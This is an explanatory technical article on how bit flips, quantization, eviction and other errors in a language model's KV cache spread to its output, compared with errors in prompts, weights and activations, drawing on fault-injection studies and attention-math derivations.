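# How language models respond to corruption of their cached memory, compared with errors in prompts, activations and weights

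## What is a language model's working memory, and how can it be corrupted?

A language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time. To produce each piece, it uses the results of calculations it has already done on all the preceding text. The software that runs the model stores these results in the key-value cache, or KV cache, which is usually in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) that does the computing. The cache resembles a working memory in that it grows with the text, every new piece depends on it, and the software discards it when no request needs it.

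Cached numbers can be corrupted in several ways. A hardware fault can change a single digit in memory, and a software error can give one request part of another request's cache. Engineers deliberately degrade the cache slightly when they store its numbers less precisely or discard parts of it to save space, and an attacker might damage it maliciously. Errors can also enter the prompt, which is the text the model receives; the weights, which are the billions of fixed numbers that training produced; and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text. Whether the cache is more fragile than these other places depends a good deal on which calculations use a number and how long it stays in memory.

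### From prompt to answer

Suppose a software company runs a support assistant. Every conversation starts with the same instructions, called the system prompt, which tell the model to help with technical questions and decline medical ones. A customer then asks how to reset a password, and the instructions and the question together form the prompt. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, used a similar system prompt in experiments on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters.

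The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses that number to look up a row in a large table of weights. The row is the token's embedding, a vector of a few thousand numbers. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) studies how faults spread in three models of 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters. In one of them, Phi-3.5-mini, each embedding has 3,072 numbers. After this lookup, the model handles only vectors, one per token.

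The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 in Phi-3.5-mini. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron processes each token separately. The perceptron expands the token's vector, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result. Both parts add their output to the vector they receive, so information that a layer doesn't change carries through to the next one. Normalisation steps keep the numbers within a workable range.

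The cache comes from attention. In each layer, the model multiplies a token's vector by three sets of weights to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into proportions, and mixes the values in those proportions. Roughly, an earlier token's key determines how much a later token draws on it, and its value is the information the later token receives.

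After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score, while sampling picks one at random, favouring tokens with higher scores.

This happens in two stages. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, stores the keys and values of every token in every layer, and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it runs the token it has just produced through the layers, adds a new key and value to the cache for each of several parallel attention heads in every layer, and produces the next token. It repeats this until the answer is complete. For their experiments, Huang and colleagues split prefill further into the pass that builds the cache and the step that produces the first token, because an error while building the cache damages the stored context, while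 an error in producing the first token directly affects the start of the answer.

A cached key or value is thus an activation that the software has kept. It is computed like any other activation, but later computations reuse it.

### Why the cache exists, and who shares it

The keys and values of a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Text added later cannot change them, so the model can compute them once and reuse them. Without the cache, it would have to process the entire text again for every new token.

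The drawback of the cache is that it uses memory. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) puts the cache of Qwen2-7B at 0.875 MB for every 16 tokens. In the paper's request logs from Alibaba's cloud, the average text request in a continuing conversation was 5,953 tokens long. At that length, Qwen2-7B's cache for one request would take up about 325 MB.

For the same reason, a server can reuse the cache across the turns of a conversation. When a customer sends a second message, the prompt contains the whole first exchange again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that, without a cache, the system behind the company's coding assistant would have to reprocess the full history on every turn. Prefix caching extends this reuse across different conversations. If a thousand customers talk to the support assistant, their prompts all open with the same instructions,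 so the keys and values of those instructions are the same. The server can compute them once and reuse them for every request.

The best-documented implementation is vLLM's, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. vLLM divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens by default and labels every full block with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and the label of the block before it. Two requests can therefore share a block only if their texts are identical from the first token to the end of that block. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* gives an example with blocks of four tokens, in which the first ten tokens of a new 14-token prompt match an earlier prompt. The new request reuses the first two blocks, or eight tokens, and computes the rest, because only two of the third block's four tokens match. A block that lies entirely within a shared opening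 text is called a prefix block.

vLLM describes the technique as one that does not change a model's outputs, and Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the documentation for the company's own service, likewise promises a response identical to the one without caching. Both statements assume that the stored numbers stay as the model computed them. The labels in vLLM offer no help if they do not, since the program derives a label from the tokens and not from the keys and values inside the block. A block with a damaged number keeps its label, and the next request with the same opening text will use it.

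Sharing is common in practice. Wang and colleagues calculated that, with unlimited storage, 62 per cent of the blocks in a log of consumer traffic and 54 per cent in a log of business traffic could have come from an earlier request. In the business log, nearly all of that reuse came from single requests that repeated a system prompt. Reuse between different users was rare in both logs, but a "user" in the business log is an account that calls the model from a program, and one such account may represent an application with many customers.

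### How far an error reaches and how long it lasts

The table lists the four places where an error can occur. The cache has two rows because a request's own part of it behaves very differently from a shared prefix block.

| Place | What an error there reaches | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One request, from the wrong token onwards; every request with that opening text if the mistake is in a shared system prompt | As long as the text stays in the conversation or the template |
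| Weights | Every request that this copy of the model serves | Until someone reloads the weights |
| Activations | The token in progress; during prefill, later tokens of the prompt too | One pass through the layers, unless the error enters the cache or changes the emitted token |
| KV cache, a request's own part | One request: every token that the model generates afterwards | Until the software evicts or overwrites the entries, possibly several turns later |
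| KV cache, shared prefix block | All requests that share the prefix and use that copy | Until the software evicts the block |

The row for activations leaves out the most. Huang and colleagues point out that a fault in an activation during decoding usually affects only the pass in which it occurs. If the emitted token stays the same, the following steps proceed normally. But the error can also last beyond that pass. If it occurs before a layer computes its keys and values, the wrong keys and values go into the cache. If it changes the emitted token, that token becomes part of the text, and the rest of the answer builds on it. A fault during the prefill of a shared system prompt could even become an error in a prefix block, which has a much wider reach. The four places therefore describe where an error starts, and it can spread from one to another.

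Damage to a shared block affects new requests and continuing conversations differently. When a new request arrives after the damage, the model computes the keys and values of its question from a faulty prefix, so the error also spreads into the request's private part of the cache. In a continuing conversation, the earlier turns were cached before the fault, so only the new tokens and a few at the end of the prompt use the damaged block. Yamamoto and Matsuura therefore tested the two kinds of request separately.

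How long a damaged block survives depends on the server. In an earlier paper, *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) explain that vLLM never rewrites a full block. When space runs short, it evicts the blocks that have gone unused for longest, so the most popular prefixes stay longest. In the business traffic in the Alibaba logs, 99 per cent of blocks were last reused within 97 seconds, but the longest-lived block was still in use after 20 hours. Wang and colleagues attribute such long lives to system prompts. An error in a cached system prompt can therefore last much longer than one in a typical block.

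Commercial services set their own limits on how long caches last and who shares them. Anthropic deletes cached prefixes after five minutes without use by default, or after an hour for a higher price, so a prompt in steady use can stay cached for much longer. It never shares caches between organisations. On a service with such rules, a damaged block could be reused in many requests, but only those from a single organisation.

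### What a flipped bit does to a number

Computers store the numbers in weights, activations and cache as strings of binary digits, and a bit flip changes one digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. How much this changes the number depends almost entirely on which digit flips.

Many current models use bfloat16, or BF16, which takes 16 bits per number. One bit holds the sign. Eight hold an exponent, which sets the order of magnitude, and the remaining seven hold the mantissa, which fills in the detail. For ordinary numbers the value is

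(−1)^S × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + M/128)

where S, E and M are the sign, exponent and mantissa read as whole numbers. The number 0.5 has S = 0, E = 126 and M = 0, because 2^(126 − 127) is one half. Flipping the top bit of the mantissa makes M equal to 64, and the value becomes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Flipping the top bit of the exponent adds 128 to E, and the value becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38.

An older format, float16, also has 16 bits but divides them differently, with five for the exponent and ten for the mantissa. It describes a number more finely and covers a much smaller range. The same flips in 0.5 give:

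| Bit that flips | BF16 | float16 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.5039 | 0.5005 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10^−20 | 0.00195 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 | 32,768 |

In both formats, flipping the top exponent bit causes the most extreme changes, and the result depends on the original number. The flip turns 1 into infinity and 1.5 into "not a number", a special code that invalidates most calculations that use it. In numbers of 2 or more, that bit is already set, so flipping it shrinks the number instead. For example, 4 becomes roughly 10^−38 in BF16, which is effectively zero.

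Differences in number format make studies harder to compare. Huang and colleagues ran most of their experiments in float16, whereas Yamamoto and Matsuura worked in BF16. Engineers number the bits from 0 at the lowest end of the mantissa to 15 at the sign, so bit 14 is the top exponent bit in both formats, but flipping it in a value of 0.5 produces an error more than 10^33 times larger in BF16 than in float16. Bit 6 is the top mantissa bit in BF16 but a fairly minor one in float16. When a study averages over randomly chosen bits, one flip in sixteen lands on bit 14, and those flips may dominate the result.

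### Random, structured and targeted errors

An error is random when its location and form are determined by chance. The standard example is the soft error, a transient fault that changes a value without harming the hardware. A high-energy particle can cause one, for instance. Researchers usually study such errors through fault injection, which means changing a value in software and comparing the output with that of an undisturbed run. Huang and colleagues ran ten trials for every test question, each time flipping one bit at a random place in the model.

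Testing one bit flip per run is partly a convention. Many GPUs can use error-correcting memory (ECC), which repairs one wrong bit in a stored word and detects two, but may miss three. Single-flip experiments therefore describe hardware where ECC is absent or switched off, or circuits inside the processor that ECC does not cover. Yamamoto and Matsuura report that some cloud providers switch ECC off by default. Huang and colleagues also defend using single flips because one bit is the smallest possible disturbance.

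Structured errors follow a rule. Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits, which adds a small rounding error to every number. Eviction within a running request removes the keys and values of whole tokens, usually those estimated to matter least. Software faults can also be structured. If two different texts received the same hash, a request for one would get a block whose numbers were correct for the other text. According to vLLM, its early hashing did not rule this out. Since version 0.11, it has by default used SHA-256, a cryptographic hash for which such collisions are not a practical worry.

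A targeted error is one whose place or form someone has chosen, either to do the most damage or to produce a particular output. A system may withstand nearly every random flip and still fail at the one an attacker would pick, so results for random errors may not hold for targeted ones. Some experiments combine the two kinds. In both of their papers, Yamamoto and Matsuura choose which bit of a number to flip but pick the number at random from the cached prompt.

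### Measuring the damage

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly when nothing is wrong. A fault then changes 200 of those 900 answers, and 12 of the changed answers are incorrect. The model also now correctly answers five of the 100 questions it used to get wrong.

Accuracy has fallen from 90.0 to 89.3 per cent, a drop of 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy drop is the most common measure, and Huang and colleagues use it throughout. It is easy to compare across tasks, but lucky corrections cancel out new mistakes, and it doesn't count changes to an answer that leave its mark the same. On multiple-choice questions, the first generated token normally settles the answer, so a fault later in decoding cannot affect the score.

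The change rate is the share of outputs that differ from those of the undisturbed run. Yamamoto and Matsuura compute it over the answers that were originally correct, which in this example gives 200 out of 900, or 22 per cent. Their harm rate is the share of originally correct answers that became incorrect, here 12 out of 900, or 1.3 per cent. Dividing the harm rate by the change rate gives the share of changes that do harm, 6 per cent. In their earlier paper, they measured change over all requests, right or wrong, and stopped every answer at 128 tokens, whereas in the later work they allowed 512 or 1,024. A longer answer has more places where it can diverge, so change rates from the two papers are not directly comparable.

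Change rates also need a baseline, because answers can change without any fault. When a server processes requests together in batches, the make-up of a batch slightly alters the rounding in its calculations, which can be enough to change an answer. Yamamoto and Matsuura found that, with no fault present, a different batch changed 11 per cent of Qwen3-8B's answers to a set of Python programming problems but made none of them wrong. Such changes can happen when the margin, the gap in log-probability between the two most likely next tokens, is tiny. Almost any disturbance can then reverse the order of the two, and because each token depends on the ones before, a single reversal can change the rest of the answer. A high change rate may therefore reflect tiny margins as much as the severity of the fault. To address this, Yamamoto and Matsuura checked that repeated runs without a flip gave identical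 outputs.

Collapse refers to output that has become incoherent or repetitive. Yamamoto and Matsuura count a flip as a collapse if it changes the answer to every request in the test and the new answers have an average ROUGE-L score below 0.1. ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words two texts share in the same order. An operator can notice a collapse, but a silent change leaves the answer coherent, so nobody has reason to suspect it without a clean answer for comparison.

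These measures all describe outputs. The errors themselves are much harder to put on one scale. A typo changes letters, which may change one token or split a word into several, and each new token has its own keys and values in every layer. The block size that Yamamoto and Matsuura give for Qwen3-8B implies that the cache holds 73,728 numbers per token. A typo can replace nearly all of a token's numbers and change those of every later token, but the new numbers are consistent with each other because the model computes them from a text that someone might well have written. A bit flip changes only one number, by less than one per cent or by a factor of 2^128, and possibly to a value that no text would produce. A noise vector slightly changes all the numbers in a layer's output. Researchers usually state its size relative to the length of the vector they add it to, which makes it comparable with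 other noise in the same layer, but less clearly with noise elsewhere.

The typo is by far the largest of the three errors if we count how many numbers each one alters, but the bit flip could be the largest by dozens of orders of magnitude if we measure the greatest change in any one number. Another way to compare errors is to apply the same event, such as one random bit flip, to a weight, an activation and a cached value in turn. This works fairly well for those three, but not for the prompt, where flipping a bit in a token's number would usually produce an unrelated token rather than something like a typing mistake.

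## How does an error in a cached key or value reach the output?

A damaged number in the cache has no effect until attention reads it. Attention is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how the error changes its output, but we need approximations and measurements to follow the error through the rest of the network. The error changes the text only if it changes which token the model picks.

### Two routes through attention

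Take one attention head at one step of decoding. The current token has a query q, and every cached token j has a key k_j and a value v_j, all of them vectors of length d (128 in Qwen3-8B). With s_j for a cached token's score, a_j for its weight and o for the head's output, the calculation is:

s_j = q·k_j / √d

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_i)

o = Σ a_j v_j

The middle step, the softmax function, makes every weight positive and their sum 1.

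Suppose an error δ gets into the value v_j. The attention weights don't depend on the values, so they stay the same, and the output becomes o + a_j δ. This is exact for an error of any size.

An error δ in the key k_j takes a longer route. It changes that token's score by Δs = q·δ/√d and leaves the other scores alone. But the weights still have to add up to 1, so whatever weight token j gains, the other tokens lose. Multiplying exp(s_j) by exp(Δs) and dividing by the new total gives an output shift of

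a_j (exp(Δs) − 1) / (1 + a_j (exp(Δs) − 1)) × (v_j − o)

When Δs is small, this is close to a_j Δs (v_j − o). The output moves towards the token's value if the score rises and away if it falls. The shift is larger when that value is further from the head's original average.

Suppose three cached tokens have attention weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 10.

| Error | Weights afterwards | Output |
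|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 2.10 |
| Third value rises by 1 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 2.20 |
| Third token's score rises by 1 | 0.60, 0.17, 0.23 | 3.26 |
| First token's score rises by 1 | 0.86, 0.09, 0.05 | 1.50 |
| Third token's score rises by 10 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Third token disappears | 0.78, 0.22, 0 | 1.22 |

Attention multiplies the value error by 0.1. The key error that raises the third token's score by 1 increases its weight from 0.10 to about 0.23 and moves the output by 1.16. The small-error formula gives 0.79, which is about a third too low. The same rise in the first token's score moves the output by only 0.60, although that token has seven times the weight, because its value is already close to the output.

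The table also shows that a key error has a limited effect. In one head at one step, it can at most give one token all the weight or none of it, so the output stays within the range of the cached values. A value error has no such limit. Flipping the top exponent bit turns a BF16 value of 0.5 into 1.7 × 10^38, and even with an attention weight of 0.1, that value adds 1.7 × 10^37 to the output. The same flip in a key makes the head attend only to that token or ignore it, unless the arithmetic overflows and returns "not a number". In both of their papers, Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped bits only in cached values, because values have the most direct path to the output. Their figures therefore describe only value errors, and key errors could well behave differently.

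The size of a key error δ is a poor predictor of its effect. Only the part of δ that lies along the query changes the score, so an error at right angles to the query has no effect on that step, though it may affect the next token, which has a different query. Adding the same vector to every key also has no effect, because it shifts all the scores equally and the softmax cancels the shift. *HeadQ* (2026), which presents a method for correcting quantized caches, relies on this fact and points out that the average squared error in the stored keys therefore cannot rank two damaged caches by their effect on attention.

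When every entry has a small error, as after quantization, value errors partly cancel out. *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant* (2026) gives the reduction as 1/√S for S tokens, and contrasts this with key errors, which can rank the wrong token first and so replace the whole output. The cancellation depends on attention being spread out, so a head that concentrates on one token gets little benefit. With attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, independent errors of equal size leave a combined error 0.73 times as large as a single one, compared with 0.58 for three equal weights.

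Whether the cache is more sensitive to errors in keys or values depends on the kind of error. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied Ouro and Huginn, which run the same layers several times. For small errors of equal size, values accounted for 94 per cent of the cache's total sensitivity. But when the stored numbers were reduced to four bits, keys caused 89 per cent of the change in the model's predictions, because their rounding errors were much larger.

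This assumes that the cache stores keys and values separately. Models with multi-head latent attention, such as DeepSeek-V2, instead store a compressed content vector and a small separate key for the token's position. They derive both the value and most of the key from the content vector, so an error in that vector can change both the attention weights and the values they are applied to.

### Which entries matter most

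Research on eviction has looked at this most closely, because an eviction method must predict which entries the model can do without. Removing token j completely is the extreme case of a key error, in which its score falls to minus infinity. The formula for key errors then gives a shift of

a_j / (1 − a_j) × (o − v_j)

Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression in *DropKV* and use its length to decide which entries to discard. In the example, the expression accounts for the fall from 2.10 to 1.22 when the third token is removed.

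Earlier methods mostly kept the tokens with the highest attention weights. Feng, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *CriticalKV*, a paper in the proceedings of ICML 2026, asked whether the weights are enough. They measured the damage after the output projection, W_O, the matrix of weights that carries a head's output into the rest of the model, and derived an upper limit on it. In that limit, each retained entry counts in proportion to

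a_j × ‖v_j W_O‖

which is its attention weight times the size of its value as the rest of the model receives it. A token with a moderate weight and a large projected value can thus matter more than one with a high weight and a small value. The argument requires the retained entries to hold more than half of the attention weight between them. The method therefore spends half of its budget on the highest weights and the other half on the highest products.

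Feng and colleagues tested this criterion on 200 news texts with the cache cut to 20 per cent. Compared with selection by attention weight alone, it reduced the change in attention output in 92 per cent of the heads of Llama-3.1-8B and 86 per cent of those of Mistral-7B, and the benefit grew from layer to layer. On a long-context benchmark with 40 per cent of the cache, adding the criterion to one existing method also raised Llama's score from 78.4 to 86.3, compared with 91.1 with the full cache.

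The product is only a worst-case measure, and it can mislead for the first tokens of a text. Many models give a large share of their attention to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are. Researchers call them attention sinks, and StreamingLLM, an early eviction method, keeps a few of them because this helps attention keep working. Suppose such a token has a weight of 0.7 and a value close to zero. Its product is also close to zero, so it looks safe to remove. But removing it would shift the output by 0.7/0.3 times its current value, according to the exact formula. The output would more than triple because the other tokens would take over the sink's weight. Reserving half the budget for the tokens with the highest weights guards against this mistake. *QuantMLA* (2026), which compresses the caches of latent-attention models, keeps sink tokens in full BF16. In a service with a shared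 system prompt, these tokens are in the first prefix block.

*OBCache* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the damage from losing a key and from losing a value separately. The estimated damage is a_j²‖v_j‖² for setting a value to zero and (a_j s_j)²‖v_j − o‖² for setting a key to zero, each summed over recent queries. These are the squares of the two small-error shifts above, with the whole vector as the error. The paper adds that losing a key generally does more damage, because it alters the whole distribution of attention. By its formulas, that is true only when |s_j| × ‖v_j − o‖ exceeds ‖v_j‖. Setting a key to zero also differs from deleting the token, because it makes the token's score zero, so a token whose score was negative gains weight.

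When several cached entries are removed together, their effects seem more likely to add up than to cancel. Zhang and colleagues looked at the low-attention tokens that a method would discard and checked whether the shifts caused by removing each one all pointed at least slightly in a common direction. They did in about 91 per cent of the cases examined in long-context versions of Llama and Mistral, and in 77 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, though the alignment was usually weak.

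### From the attention output to the next token

In each layer, the model concatenates the outputs of its attention heads, multiplies them by W_O and adds the result to the current token's running vector, called the residual stream. An error in this vector carries on through later layers towards the output unless something cancels it. In many current models, a group of heads shares each cached key and value, so a single damaged entry affects several heads, each of which gives it a different attention weight.

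*Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026) calculates the disturbance that a layer adds to the residual stream in this way, as a sum over heads, and follows it along the direct path to the output. It treats the response of the later layers, which can be large, as approximation error. In the worst sequence of the looped-model study, a calculation that treated the network as linear predicted 11.5 times the measured change, because the network's response levelled off as the error grew. Later layers can also repair a disturbance, as a later section discusses.

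Before each attention step and each perceptron, the model normalises the vector, rescaling it to a standard size. A small error stays in roughly the same proportion to the rest of the vector, but an error of 10^37 makes up almost the whole vector, so rescaling shrinks the information about the text to almost nothing. This is probably one reason why flips in the upper exponent bits can make the output collapse, while most other flips leave it coherent.

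An output matrix turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The gap between the two highest logits equals the gap between their log-probabilities, so either gives the margin. Under greedy decoding, an error has no effect on the text unless it changes the logits relative to each other by more than this margin. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) state that the chosen token changes if and only if another token's logit rises, relative to the top token's, by more than the original gap between them.

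Suppose the two highest logits are 12.0 and 11.7. An error that adds 5 to both doesn't change which token is chosen, but one that lowers the first by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2 does, because the combined shift of 0.4 exceeds the margin of 0.3. The chosen token cannot change if every logit changes by less than half the margin.

Du and colleagues show that whether a small error changes the output can depend heavily on the margin. They ran the same models in BF16 and float16, a change that slightly disturbs every calculation. TinyLlama-1.1B produced different text on 59 of 100 maths problems. In the last layer, the disturbance was about as large where the outputs diverged (1.02) as where they agreed (1.14), but the margin was 0.04 where they diverged and 5.7 where they agreed. These were rounding errors in a small model, and a much larger error in the cache could change the output even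 where the margin is large.

Two other studies of rounding effects report a median margin of 0.125 where a token changed: *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), which compared processors, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), which compared batches. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so many of these changes may involve tokens separated by a single rounding step. Yamamoto and Matsuura saw a similar pattern when they damaged the cache of Qwen3-8B. On three of their four tasks, an answer's smallest margin was the better of two predictors of whether a flip would change it. The exception was multiple-choice reasoning questions, where nearly every answer changed in at least one trial.

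Sampling removes the threshold. Any shift in the logits changes the odds of each token a little, even when the order stays the same.

### Why one changed token can redirect the answer

Once one token differs, the queries, keys and values at that position differ too, and the model chooses each later token based on the changed text. In Du and colleagues' test, where answers could run to 256 tokens, 24 of the 59 diverging pairs differed in length, in one case by 236 tokens. A change can also stay local. In an example from Yamamoto and Matsuura, a flip replaced "Helium" with "Oxygen" in a description of a picture and left the rest of the answer almost the same.

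A change at any one token is rare, but the chance of at least one grows with the length of the answer. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that, in Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, using a different batch size changed the next token at between 0.32 and 0.59 per cent of steps where the two runs had agreed until then. If the steps were independent, between 47 and 69 per cent of 200-token answers would diverge.

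An error in the cache can affect every one of those steps. The model computes a new query each time but reads the same damaged entry. A value error therefore shifts the head's output by that step's attention weight times δ, and a key error shifts the score by an amount that depends on the new query. The stored error itself stays the same. It has the most effect at steps where the model attends strongly to the damaged token and the margin is narrow, and it may have no effect for a hundred tokens before that.

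An error in a cached key or value can also cause errors in new cache entries. An error in layer 10 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers disturbs the current token's vector, so the keys and values that this token adds to the cache in layers 11 to 36 are slightly wrong. New entries in layers 1 to 10 are still correct as long as the emitted tokens stay the same. An error in the last layer can affect only the choice of token, because there are no later layers.

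### How errors elsewhere take a different path

An activation error during decoding enters the residual stream once. If it doesn't change the emitted token, the only remaining effect is any wrong keys and values cached for the affected token in later layers, which act like small cache errors at one position.

If a weight is wrong by e, the result is wrong by e times the number the weight multiplies, so the error may be large for one token and zero for the next. The model also uses the faulty weight during prefill, so most of the keys and values in the cache may be slightly wrong. Reloading the weights does not correct these keys and values, which stay wrong until the software recomputes them.

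Changing a prompt token puts an error δ in every cached entry from that position on, except the first layer's entries for later tokens. But these errors are consistent with each other, so the output changes as it would for any different prompt, and may change just as a reader would expect.

### Testing a published bound

In principle, one could identify harmless cache errors in advance by bounding the change in the logits and comparing that bound with half the margin. *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2025) offers such a bound and reports experiments that added noise to cached keys, rotated them or set them to zero. According to its theorem, if the error in each cached key has length at most E, the next-token logits change by at most E × ‖q‖.

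The first step of the proof is sound. A score changes by q·δ/√d, which is at most ‖q‖ × E/√d, and the softmax turns a limited change in scores into a limited change in weights. The mistake is in the next step, where the proof "scales back" from scores to logits. There is one score for each cached token and one logit for each token in the vocabulary, and the cached values, the output projection, all the later layers and the output matrix come between them. In the three-token example, raising the third token's score by 1 moves the head's output by 1.2 when that token's value is 10, and by 132 when it is 1,000. The theorem's limit is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the values.

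The stated limit on the scores also has a smaller problem, because E limits the total error over all keys in the main text but the error in each key in the appendix. If n keys can each be wrong by E, the list of scores can change by √(n/d) × ‖q‖ × E, which exceeds the stated limit when there are more tokens than dimensions. For GPT-2 Medium, with 64 dimensions per head and the 512-token inputs that Hossain and colleagues used, the true limit is 2.8 times higher.

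The extension to several heads multiplies the change in scores by W_O, although W_O acts on the heads' outputs. The treatment of normalisation wrongly assumes that it never enlarges a difference. Normalisation divides by the spread of the vector's numbers, so a spread of 0.1 makes every difference about ten times larger.

Part of the bound can be repaired. Let V be the length of the longest cached value, E_k the largest key error and E_v the largest value error. For one head, *AgentKVShift* (2026) then gives

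change in output ≤ V × ‖q‖ × E_k / √d + E_v

*FAD-KV* (2026) proves a similar result with twice the constant on the key term. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (2026) instead bounds the key term by 2V times the share of attention weight that has moved. Since that share cannot exceed 1, key errors cannot move a head's output by more than 2V.

To get from there to the logits, one would have to multiply by the size of W_O, the most that the remaining layers can amplify a disturbance, and the size of the output matrix. Du and colleagues measured the effect of the output matrix in TinyLlama. The difference between two runs grew about fivefold, from 0.92 in the final vector to 4.63 across all 32,000 logits, or about 0.026 per logit. The amplification in the earlier layers is much harder to determine. A worst-case figure multiplied over dozens of layers would probably be too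 large to be a useful limit, and a typical figure would not guarantee that the error stays small.

Hossain and colleagues state that the logit changes they measured stayed well below their bound in every model and layer, but they give no measurements to support this. Their argument shows only that, for a given query, a key error changes a token's attention score by at most an amount proportional to the error's length times the query's length. This limit also holds for the deliberately optimised errors that they exclude from the theorem, provided those errors keep to the same length. The argument does not cover errors in cached values.

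## Under the same random hardware fault, which suffers most: weights, activations or cache?

When researchers flip one random bit per request, the most harmful location depends on the length of the answer and when the fault occurs. On multiple-choice questions, an activation flip reduces accuracy the most if it happens while the model is choosing its first token. On maths and programming problems, which need longer answers, weight flips do more damage on average. A cache flip reduces accuracy less than a weight flip, but the published figures for that comparison come from a single multiple-choice test.

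### One injector for all three places

Most of this evidence comes from LLMFI, a fault injector that Huang and colleagues built. It changes one number in a chosen part of the network at a chosen moment while the model runs. An activation fault flips a bit in a result immediately after the model computes it, a weight fault flips a bit in a weight before the model uses it, and a cache fault flips a bit in a stored key or value.

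The experiments covered Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters), DeepSeek-7B-chat (6.9 billion) and Gemma-7B (8.5 billion), in float16 with greedy decoding. Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B behaved similarly in extra tests. Huang and colleagues tested weight and activation faults on all 13 tasks (nine multiple-choice, two maths and two programming), but their cache figures are for ARC, a set of school science questions.

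The table gives the loss of accuracy on ARC in percentage points. Without faults, Phi scored 85.20 per cent, DeepSeek 62.31 and Gemma 81.41.

| Place and time of the flip | Phi | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, first token | 3.44 | 2.33 | 2.92 |
| Weight, prefill | 1.38 | 1.29 | 1.46 |
| Activation, prefill | 1.12 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Weight, first token | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Cached key or value | 0.78 | 0.23 | between 0.23 and 0.78 |
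| Activation, decode | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Weight, decode | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two decode rows show how noisy the scores are. A fault during decode comes too late to affect these answers, yet Phi's score changed by 0.17 points, and DeepSeek's score on WinoGrande, another multiple-choice test, changed by 0.23. Huang and colleagues attribute such changes to the program that extracts answers from the output. Cache faults lowered DeepSeek's score by no more than this noise.

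Although LLMFI ran every question ten times, the published accuracies for weight and activation faults all match whole numbers of questions out of 1,162, so we can read the differences as counts of answers. In prefill, Phi lost 16 answers to weight faults and 13 to activation faults, which is too close to rank them. The gaps are more convincing for DeepSeek, which lost 15 to weight faults and 2 to activation faults, and for Gemma, which lost 17 and 5. When activation faults struck at the first token, Phi lost 40 answers, DeepSeek 27 and Gemma 34. Huang and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

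LLMFI computes the first token in a separate pass that takes only the cache from prefill, so an activation fault during prefill can reach the answer only through the cache. This makes it an indirect cache fault. It is broader than a direct flip in the cache because one wrong activation can disturb keys and values in every later layer, yet it did only slightly more damage than a direct flip in Phi and slightly less in DeepSeek. A weight fault during prefill also damages the cache, and the weight is still wrong when the model generates its first token.

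The high figure for activations at the first token applies to a brief stage when only one token passes through the model and the answer depends directly on it. On an ordinary server, this stage is the end of prefill. With a thousand-token prompt, it makes up about a thousandth of the work, so a fault at a random moment would nearly always hit another token, and the average damage would be much closer to the prefill figure.

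LLMFI's results also measure the loss per fault, but a random memory fault is more likely to hit whatever takes up more memory. *Kelle* (Xia and Zhang, 2025), a design for running language models on small devices, puts the cache of LLaMA2-7B at 4 GB for 8,192 tokens in float16. The model's 7 billion weights take up about 14 GB in the same format. With one request of that length, a random flip would hit a weight about three and a half times as often as a cached number. On a server that handles many long requests at once, the cache could take up more memory than the weights and be hit more often.

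### Longer answers shift the damage to the weights

The order changes when the model has to write more than one decisive token. The next table shows the losses averaged over the three models. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, GSM8K and MATH500 have maths problems, and HumanEval and MBPP have programming problems.

| Task | Activation, prefill | Weight, prefill | Activation, first token | Weight, first token |
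|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.90 | 1.66 | 4.24 | 0.59 |
| GSM8K | 0.83 | 1.93 | 1.25 | 2.20 |
| MATH500 | 1.07 | 1.74 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| HumanEval | 2.25 | 4.20 | 3.95 | 5.00 |
| MBPP | 1.23 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.59 |

On all four generative tasks, weight faults lower scores more than activation faults at the same stage. Huang and colleagues attribute this to weight errors lasting longer and disturbing every later token. The largest loss is 5 points on HumanEval, or about eight of its 164 problems, so the figure is less precise than it sounds.

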